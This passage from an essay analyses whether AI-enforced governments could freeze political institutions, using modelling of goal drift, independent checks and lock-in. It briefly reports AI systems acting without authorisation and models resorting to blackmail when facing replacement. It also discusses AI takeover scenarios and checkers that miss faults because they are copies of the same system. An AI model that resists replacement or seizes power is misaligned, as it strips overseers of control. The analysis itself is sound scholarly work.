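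Copying would remove several of these causes. The founder of an AI-run institution would never have to leave. Finnveden and his coauthors list hunger, ageing, social pressure and new information as reasons why people's values change. Of these, an AI official would need to be exposed only to new information. A dominant government could also stop software from decaying by keeping its old hardware in production and changing as little as possible.

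But the government will need to update its systems if it wants to keep improving them or has to fix security flaws that hackers have found, and any update could change their goals. Suppose it updates its enforcement system every week, and each update has a one in 10,000 chance of changing the system's goals without anybody noticing. The chance of such a change is then about 0.5 percent a year, and the median time until the first one is 133 years.

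If two independent checks each catch 99 percent of the bad updates, the median rises to about 1.3 million years. This is why Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman strongly emphasize having many systems check one another. However, the calculation depends on the checks being independent. If both checkers are copies of the same system, the second will tend to miss whatever the first one missed, and the median could stay close to 13,000 years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that independence is a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger disturbances. They think it is more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift, but they can't rule out sources of drift that nobody has identified.

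Hanson's objection is therefore strong against claims that institutions will last millions of years, but much weaker against the claim that future institutions will outlast past ones. Even 133 years, the figure without any checks, is seven times the median life of a national constitution.

### Enforcers that disobey

Current AI systems would be unreliable enforcers of a constitution. Developers' own reports from 2026 describe systems that sometimes did things they were not authorised to do, and in earlier tests leading models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. One police officer who occasionally ignores orders does limited harm, but if every officer in the country were a copy of the same system, they would all have the same fault.

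A defender of the entrenchment case can reply that these are early systems and that a government could wait for better ones. This is reasonable if the government is in no hurry, but a ruler who expects a coup next month or a war next year may hand control of the army to a system that nobody fully understands.

The system might then take power for itself. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* thinks that anyone who seizes power with AI will make it very easy for the AI to do this, because they have to trust it and can't easily use people to keep it in check. Finnveden and his coauthors say that if alignment fails, the most likely result is a world ruled by misaligned AI systems rather than a return to ordinary politics.

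An AI takeover would end the existing order, possibly along with the people who lived under it, so forecasts based on how long institutions had lasted in the past would have overestimated how long that order would survive. But the order that replaced it might outlast any in history, because the new rulers could copy themselves, check one another for drift and watch for rivals, as a human government would have had its AIs do.

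Even a fairly high risk of AI takeover need not shorten the life of the typical institution. Suppose an AI enforcement system has a 20 percent chance of seizing power in its first ten years, and otherwise cuts the rate of replacement from every historical cause to a tenth. An institution then has about a 23 percent chance of ending within the decade, compared with 31 percent at the historical rate for constitutions. The lower figure doesn't mean the gamble is worth taking, because most people would much prefer a new constitution to an AI takeover.

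### Rules that depend on loose enforcement

If the enforcement system instead works exactly as intended, it might end the many rules that have survived only because nobody applies them strictly.

Bullock and colleagues give the example of stop signs. Drivers often slow down at an empty junction without quite stopping, which is illegal, but the police usually ignore it. Tesla programmed a test version of its self-driving software to do the same at low speed under certain conditions. In 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had Tesla recall it. The agency could see every rolling stop the software made, and it enforced a standard that would seem draconian if applied to people. Bullock and colleagues conclude from cases like this that perfect enforcement could "calcify existing laws", because officials would no longer quietly adapt them to circumstances. It could also expose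 bad laws and force legislators to reform them.

The second idea dates back to at least 1869, when Ulysses S. Grant said in his inaugural address that he knew of no better way to get bad laws repealed than to enforce them strictly. Suppose a driver rolls through 200 empty junctions a year without stopping, the police catch one case in a thousand, and the fine is $100. The average driver pays $20 a year, and hardly anyone bothers to campaign against the law. If cameras caught every case, the same habit would cost $20,000 a year. Drivers would have to make 200 pointless stops a year, and many would write to their representatives to get the law changed.

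In their 2010 theory of gradual change, the political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen argued that institutions often change in the gap between a rule and the way people apply it. Officials with a lot of discretion can change what a rule does in practice while its wording stays the same. When officials have little discretion, people who want change have to alter the rules themselves. They replace the old rule if its defenders can't block them, and otherwise have to settle for adding new rules alongside it.

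Perfect enforcement takes away officials' discretion. On this theory, that would end slow, quiet change, and it would lead to open replacement of the rules only where nobody can veto it. In a country where the same people control both the AI police and the legislature, the rules could stop changing.

Even where the public has power, it may get rid of the enforcement and keep the rule. Arizona installed speed cameras on highways across the state in 2008. Drivers hated them, and in 2010 the state let the contract expire. The speed limits stayed, and drivers went back to breaking them. Tesla's case also ended with a change to the software rather than the law.

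People subject to perfect enforcement could most easily get a rule repealed in a democracy where the enforcement system obeys the legislature and the rule annoys a majority. Repeal is less likely if the rule annoys only a minority, such as recent immigrants or people on welfare, who may have relied on lenient officials more than anyone else. Enforcement can also fall on people with little influence because their conduct is easy to check. Bullock and colleagues mention that the US tax authority audits many low-income families who claim a particular tax credit, because their returns are simple enough for its software to handle.

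In a dictatorship, people might still get what they want if the ruler needs them. A government that depends on engineers and farmers can't safely make all of them miserable. Cameras and facial recognition are already cheap, but people still do most of the essential work, so strict enforcement may for a time provoke people who can still strike. Once machines do that work, a ruler could ignore what people want.

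Powerful people break rules too, so an AI system that applied the law to everyone would catch the ruler's friends, who could probably get the rule changed or get an exemption. Many dictators would not want perfect enforcement. When everyone is guilty of something, a ruler can choose whom to punish, and a system that punished all offenders equally would take this choice away. Rulers who kept that choice would preserve some of the leeway that lets institutions change gradually, but they would decide how the institutions changed.

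### What a lower bound requires

Past persistence is a lower bound on future persistence only if AI enforces the existing rules rather than the wishes of the people in charge. Gorbachev was leading the Soviet Union when he started his reforms. With AI systems that obeyed the general secretary, he could have carried them out against much less resistance. Systems that enforced the constitution he inherited might have stopped him. AI police that obey the president make it easier for the president to stay in office, but also to discard the constitution.

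AI enforcement will freeze institutions only if the people who control it want things to stay as they are. Some will, but others will want to rebuild society, and obedient machines would help them do it quickly. Even a ruler who wants stability has to give up some power to get it, because if the system always obeys the ruler, the rules can change whenever the ruler's opinions do. Many rulers would not want a system that could refuse their orders.

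Finally, enforcement has to hold back reform and invention as well as revolt. If it cuts revolts, coups and succession crises to a tenth of their previous rate but does nothing else, the median life of an institution rises from 19 years to about 28, using the made-up rates. But if reform and new technology together then end institutions 1.8 times as often as before, the whole gain disappears. A government could respond by blocking reform and banning new technology, but this would be safe only if all other countries stopped inventing things too.

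## Whether faster change leads to a frozen order

Both sides could also be right, one after the other. AI might bring governments down faster than ever for a while, until one of the new ones is a self-securing order, meaning one that can prevent its own replacement. If such orders are possible, each upheaval gives someone another chance to set one up, so the faster turnover predicted by skeptics of a frozen future could lead to one.

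### Repeated chances

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in their Forethought paper that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will almost certainly enter one eventually. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the probability that the society has entered one is about 1 percent after a century, 63 percent after 10,000 years, and more than 99.99 percent after 100,000 years.

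Karnofsky adds that a society that doesn't want lock-in keeps getting new chances to change its mind, and if it ever does, it might need only a few years to make lock-in permanent. He also points out that digital people, meaning minds that run on computers, could live much faster than we do. At a thousand times our speed, they would go through 100,000 years of politics in one calendar century.

In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill gives a similar answer to people who expect the constant change of the past to continue. He points out that a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in a slot. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, compares a society that has fixed its goals to a golf ball in a hole. He adds that the ball may never fall into the hole, or something may easily knock it out again.

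A roulette ball stops because friction slows it and the wheel has slots to catch it. MacAskill argues that the main causes of change will weaken as people gain control over death, succession and technology, which would slow change as friction slows the ball. But the analogy cannot show that there are stable orders for society to settle into, and in the meantime AI may be speeding up change.

The yearly chance of freezing also has to stay roughly fixed. If the chance were 1 percent in the first century and halved every century after that, the chance of ever freezing would be only about 2 percent. Finnveden and his coauthors have a good answer to this, but it works only if self-securing orders are possible. They argue that if stable states that now seem fairly likely became very unlikely for good, something must have made them so, and that would already be a kind of stabilisation. A world that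 had permanently outlawed self-securing regimes, for example, would have locked in the ban.

### Two rates

We can infer little about the next century from near-certainty after 100,000 years, so a simple model is more useful here. Each year, an existing order has a chance *h* of giving way to a new one, and each new order has a chance *q* of being self-securing. The yearly chance of freezing is *h* times *q*. All the numbers in the table are invented, though 4 percent is close to the historical rate for constitutions.

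| Replacement rate (*h*) | Chance that a new order is self-securing (*q*) | Chance of freezing each year | Chance of freezing within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.1% | 0.004% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 0.1% | 0.04% | 3.9% |
| 4% | 2% | 0.08% | 7.7% |
| 40% | 2% | 0.8% | 55% |
| 40% | 0.01% | 0.004% | 0.4% |

If AI makes turnover ten times as fast and changes nothing else, the chance of a frozen order within the century rises from 0.4 percent to 3.9 percent. If it also makes each new order twenty times as likely to be self-securing, the chance rises to 55 percent. But if turnover is ten times as fast and each new order is only a tenth as likely to be self-securing, the chance stays at 0.4 percent.

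There is also much more room for *q* to rise. A yearly chance of 4 percent can increase at most 25-fold, at which point every order falls within a year, and even the tenfold increase in the table is hard to believe for constitutions. A chance of 0.1 percent could in principle increase a thousandfold.

Most of the skeptical case is about *h*. Easier bargaining, harsher competition and faster invention are reasons to expect more replacements. A skeptic also has to show that *q* is zero, or that it falls at least as fast as *h* rises, to establish that more replacements will not end in a frozen order.

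One reason it might fall is that a regime needs time to secure itself. If building a loyal army of machines takes ten years, about 66 percent of regimes will last long enough at a replacement rate of 4 percent a year, but only 0.6 percent will at a rate of 40 percent. The tenfold rise in turnover would cut *q* by a factor of about 110, so the chance of freezing would fall. But AI may also speed up the building. If it took one year instead of ten, 60 percent of regimes would last long enough even at the higher rate.

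Competition could also reduce *q*. Tomasik notes that rival AI systems may have to improve themselves quickly, even if this makes them less reliable at keeping their goals. He expects that AI could make values drift faster than they do now unless there is a strong effort to prevent it. Human brains are fairly similar and evolve slowly, which helps explain why some values appear in every culture. Engineers, however, can change a computer's goals and design very quickly. A regime that has to release a new version of its enforcement system every month to keep up with its neighbours would struggle to guarantee what the system's goals will be in a century.

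The table treats the world as one order. If 200 countries each had an independent 0.4 percent chance of freezing within the century, the chance that at least one would freeze would be about 55 percent, though the rest of the world could keep changing. MacAskill thinks lock-in within one country could become indefinite if that country later dominated the world or could reliably keep its share of power. A country that its neighbours can conquer is not self-securing, however well it controls its own people.

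### Lock-in escape velocity

An order can become self-securing in stages. In MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", a government uses each period in power to secure one twice as long.

Finnveden and his coauthors give three reasons why a gradual process like this is easier to start. A government can spread the cost over many years, and it can begin before anyone has invented all the technology it will need. Its leaders can also put off deciding exactly what to preserve. They might start by making society stable in general and become surer of their values over hundreds of years, with no clear moment when lock-in happens.

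Whether the process leads to permanence depends on how the risk of failure changes from one stage to the next. The following table compares three invented cases in which the first stage lasts 10 years, each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before, and the chance of failing in the first stage is 10 percent.

| Chance of failure in later stages | Survive 10 stages (about 10,000 years) | Survive 17 stages (about 1.3 million years) | Survive forever |
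|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 35% | 17% | 0% |
| Falls slowly (5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on) | 74% | 70% | 0% |
| Halves each time (5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on) | 81% | 81% | 81% |

In the first case, each regime eventually fails, because repeatedly multiplying by 0.9 brings any number towards zero. The second case shows that a falling risk isn't always enough, because it has to fall so fast that its sum over all future time is finite. Toby Ord (2023) argues more generally in *The Lindy Effect* that something has a chance of lasting forever only if its total risk stays below some limit.

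MacAskill's argument requires less than this if the question is whether a regime could last a very long time rather than forever. Even if regimes had a constant 10 percent chance of failing at each stage, about one in six would reach the million-year threshold for lock-in.

But assuming a constant risk per stage is more generous than it seems, because the stages keep getting longer and the yearly risk must therefore keep falling. A 10 percent chance of failing within 10 years is about 1 percent a year. By the tenth stage, which lasts 5,120 years, it is about 0.002 percent a year. MacAskill says only that leaders could make it "very likely" that they would stay in power for the next period, and doesn't estimate the risks.

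Little in the historical record suggests that governments get safer this quickly. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that the risk of a premodern state ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries, when a regime on its way to escape velocity would need its risk to drop sharply. The risk then levelled off, which allowed a few states to last for thousands of years, but a level risk still means that states keep failing. The sample covered 324 states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*.

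Other records are not much more encouraging for rulers. *Cliophysics*, a study of African polities, found that in many countries the risk was high at first, then flat, then rose again as governments lost legitimacy. Size doesn't seem to help much either. *Cliopatria*, a database of states and empires since 3400 BCE, includes nearly 700 that grew large and lasted at least 50 years. Most, including the largest, lasted only a few centuries.

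National constitutions seem to become somewhat less likely to fail as they age, though perhaps only because the fragile ones have already gone. Ord shows that the same pattern can appear even among things that are getting weaker, because each year that something survives is evidence that its risk was low to begin with. A regime that has lasted a thousand years may therefore have a good chance of lasting another thousand, even if it has done nothing to secure its future.

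AI-run states could differ from all of these. Scheffer and his colleagues suggest that states weakened with age because of environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that extracted wealth from the population. Better planning might help with the first two, and inequality might matter less to a ruler who did not depend on human soldiers. The historical record therefore doesn't rule out escape velocity, but it is evidence against it, so defenders of the idea have to rely on an argument about technology.

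They also face risks that no ruler can reduce. Ord points out that if the risk can't fall below some fixed minimum, however small, the chance of survival eventually falls exponentially, as in radioactive decay.

Arrangements meant to keep the future open can also reach escape velocity. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill imagines that the leading country in AI pauses its most advanced development for one month. Its leaders may then decide they need another month, and then several more, but they have to choose to continue each time. If each renewal had a 90 percent chance, a one-month pause would have about a 31 percent chance of lasting a year. A commenter on the post warns that people who dislike pauses will oppose even the first month because they will see it as a slippery slope.

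### Upheaval as a reason to seek stability

Faster change could also raise *q* directly, by giving people a stronger reason to want a lasting order. Finnveden and his coauthors worry about faster wars and power shifts. MacAskill mentions that leaders might also face weapons that almost anyone could make and extremely persuasive new ideologies. Widespread surveillance would help leaders counter both of these dangers and also stay in power.

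Ordinary people might agree to a frozen order. Many groups would want to permanently ban any weapon that could destroy civilisation, because even one failure could be catastrophic. Some might accept a world government to enforce the ban, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that its constitution could last for an extremely long time. Even people with no firm views about the future might want to protect the conditions that would let later generations decide what that future should be.

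Wealth would make stability easier to afford. If AI made a country a hundred times richer, its government could spend 90 percent of national income on security and still leave people ten times as rich as they are now. Rulers who expected to live for centuries would also have more to gain from an order that lasted that long. MacAskill adds that people with strong moral views might think it reckless not to entrench those views, since the next government could be fascist.

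The French Revolution shows how upheaval can produce this demand. France adopted four constitutions between 1791 and 1799, one of which never took effect. In 1802, more than 99 percent of voters agreed to make Napoleon consul for life, according to the official count. Two years later he became a hereditary emperor. But his empire lasted only ten years before his enemies took Paris and he abdicated.

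Napoleon's fall supports the skeptic's reply that leaders who want stability may not achieve it. The chance that a new order is self-securing, *q*, depends on whether its leaders want to secure it and whether they can. The 0.1 percent in the first row of the model might come from a 10 percent chance that they want to and a 1 percent chance that they succeed if they try. If upheaval made every new government want to entrench itself, *q* would rise only to 1 percent. With a replacement rate of 40 percent a year, the chance of freezing within a century would then be about 33 percent, or zero if no government had the means to entrench itself.

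Upheaval can also make stability harder to achieve, because each group wants to preserve its own order. Finnveden and his coauthors think the difficulty of reaching agreement is a much larger obstacle than the economic cost, and they hope AI could help by enforcing compromises. However, a country can bind itself without anyone else's agreement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a country that irrevocably commits to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would hurt the country itself. In a dangerous decade, several frightened governments might make such commitments, and a later generation that wanted to disarm might be unable to.

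### Orders that last a long time but not forever

The most direct reply to the sequence argument is that self-securing orders may not exist. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Robin Hanson observes that large software systems decay. Programmers add features and fixes haphazardly, the parts come to depend on one another, and each change becomes harder than the last. The system changes less and less until somebody throws it away and writes a new one. He thinks law, firms and empires decay similarly, and that a world government might too.

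On this account, a system can become rigid because it is decaying. A world government that had stopped changing might seem able to secure itself when it was close to collapse. Hanson also accepts part of the entrenchment case, saying that rulers without outside rivals are freer to suppress dissent and entrench themselves. He leaves open whether a very simple government, with few connections between its parts, could avoid this decay.

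In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson concedes that he had missed the most worrying possibility, a competent world government with bad values. His example is a government that adopts futarchy, his own proposal for choosing policies with betting markets. He thinks that if the government's official goals were incompatible with the collapse of civilisation, the markets might steer it away from policies that led there.

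AI enforcers can decay too, since any update could change their goals. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Tomasik quotes, argues that a system that keeps modifying itself can avoid eventual failure only if it proves mathematically that each change is safe. Tomasik thinks this would be extremely hard for the kind of AI that people are building, which learns from data and is difficult to interpret. He leans towards thinking that preserving goals is pretty hard, but he considers the question very unclear.

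Skeptics may therefore be right that nothing lasts forever, but the world could still spend most of its time under very long-lasting orders. In the model's fast case, ordinary orders are replaced at 40 percent a year, and 2 percent of new orders are different. If the different ones last 1,000 years on average instead of forever, the world would go through ordinary orders for about 125 years, spend about 1,000 years under a durable one, and then start again. It would spend 89 percent of its time under durable orders, even though 98 percent of all orders were ordinary and half of those fell within a year and a half.

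In this example, past lifespans would greatly overstate how long a typical future order would last, as skeptics claim. But someone born at a random time would probably live and die under an order far older than any constitution today. With the slow numbers from the first row, the wait for a durable order would average 25,000 years, and one would be in place less than 4 percent of the time. So a skeptic has to doubt that AI could make orders last a thousand years, which is a much weaker claim than that it could make them last forever.

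### Changing rules and unchanging regimes

The model also depends on what counts as an order. Rules, regimes, the distribution of power and wealth, and values can each persist while the others change, and only the replacement of a regime gives somebody a new chance to build a self-securing one. Frequent changes to a city's noise rules, for example, don't give anyone control of the army. Much of the evidence for faster change is about rules, so it doesn't show that there will be more chances for a frozen order to form.

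Changing the rules can keep a regime in place. China has had four constitutions since 1954, and the present one has permitted private businesses that would have been illegal under the first leaders' economic policies, but the Communist Party has governed throughout. Similarly, some premodern societies survived crises and lasted much longer than others, according to the University of Exeter, but they "had to reinvent themselves in the process."

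AI could make this kind of flexibility easier to provide. A government might let citizens' agents renegotiate taxes, building permits and school timetables as often as they liked, while keeping control of the police and the rules for choosing leaders. People would have fewer reasons to revolt, because they could fix most of what annoyed them. If this cut the regime's risk of being replaced to 1 percent a year, the regime would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a century, during which citizens might rewrite the ordinary rules a thousand times.

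If reform leaves the rulers in power, fewer regimes would fall, so there would be fewer opportunities to set up a self-securing order. But the surviving regime would also have more time to secure itself. Reform that takes power away from the rulers, by contrast, can replace the regime without a revolt. A skeptic who hopes that easy renegotiation will prevent a frozen order therefore needs it to change the rules about who holds power, which rulers have most reason to protect.

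Values and beliefs might freeze even if no regime entrenches itself. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models a group of people and AI systems that learn from one another's beliefs. Whether the group finds the truth depends on its size and on how much the people and the AI systems trust each other. With 101 agents, for example, the threshold is a trust level of 0.1 on each side. In simulations, the group's beliefs moved towards the truth just below the threshold but settled on a false value every time just above it, because the agents kept mistaking echoes of their own opinions for new evidence.

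This is a very simple model of one belief, and real people also learn from events. But it describes how opinion could become fixed without anyone planning or enforcing it. MacAskill similarly thinks that harmful lock-in could happen gradually, without anyone having a long-term plan. His more hopeful example is the American founders, who wrote liberal values into a constitution. Those values have survived in modified form for over 250 years. If the United States led the way to advanced AI and built institutions on the same ideas, the founders could shape the very long-run future.

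Tomasik thinks that even if some civilisation eventually makes its goals permanent, values may drift so far before then that they would seem almost completely alien to people today. In that case, the period of rapid change would determine which values became permanent.
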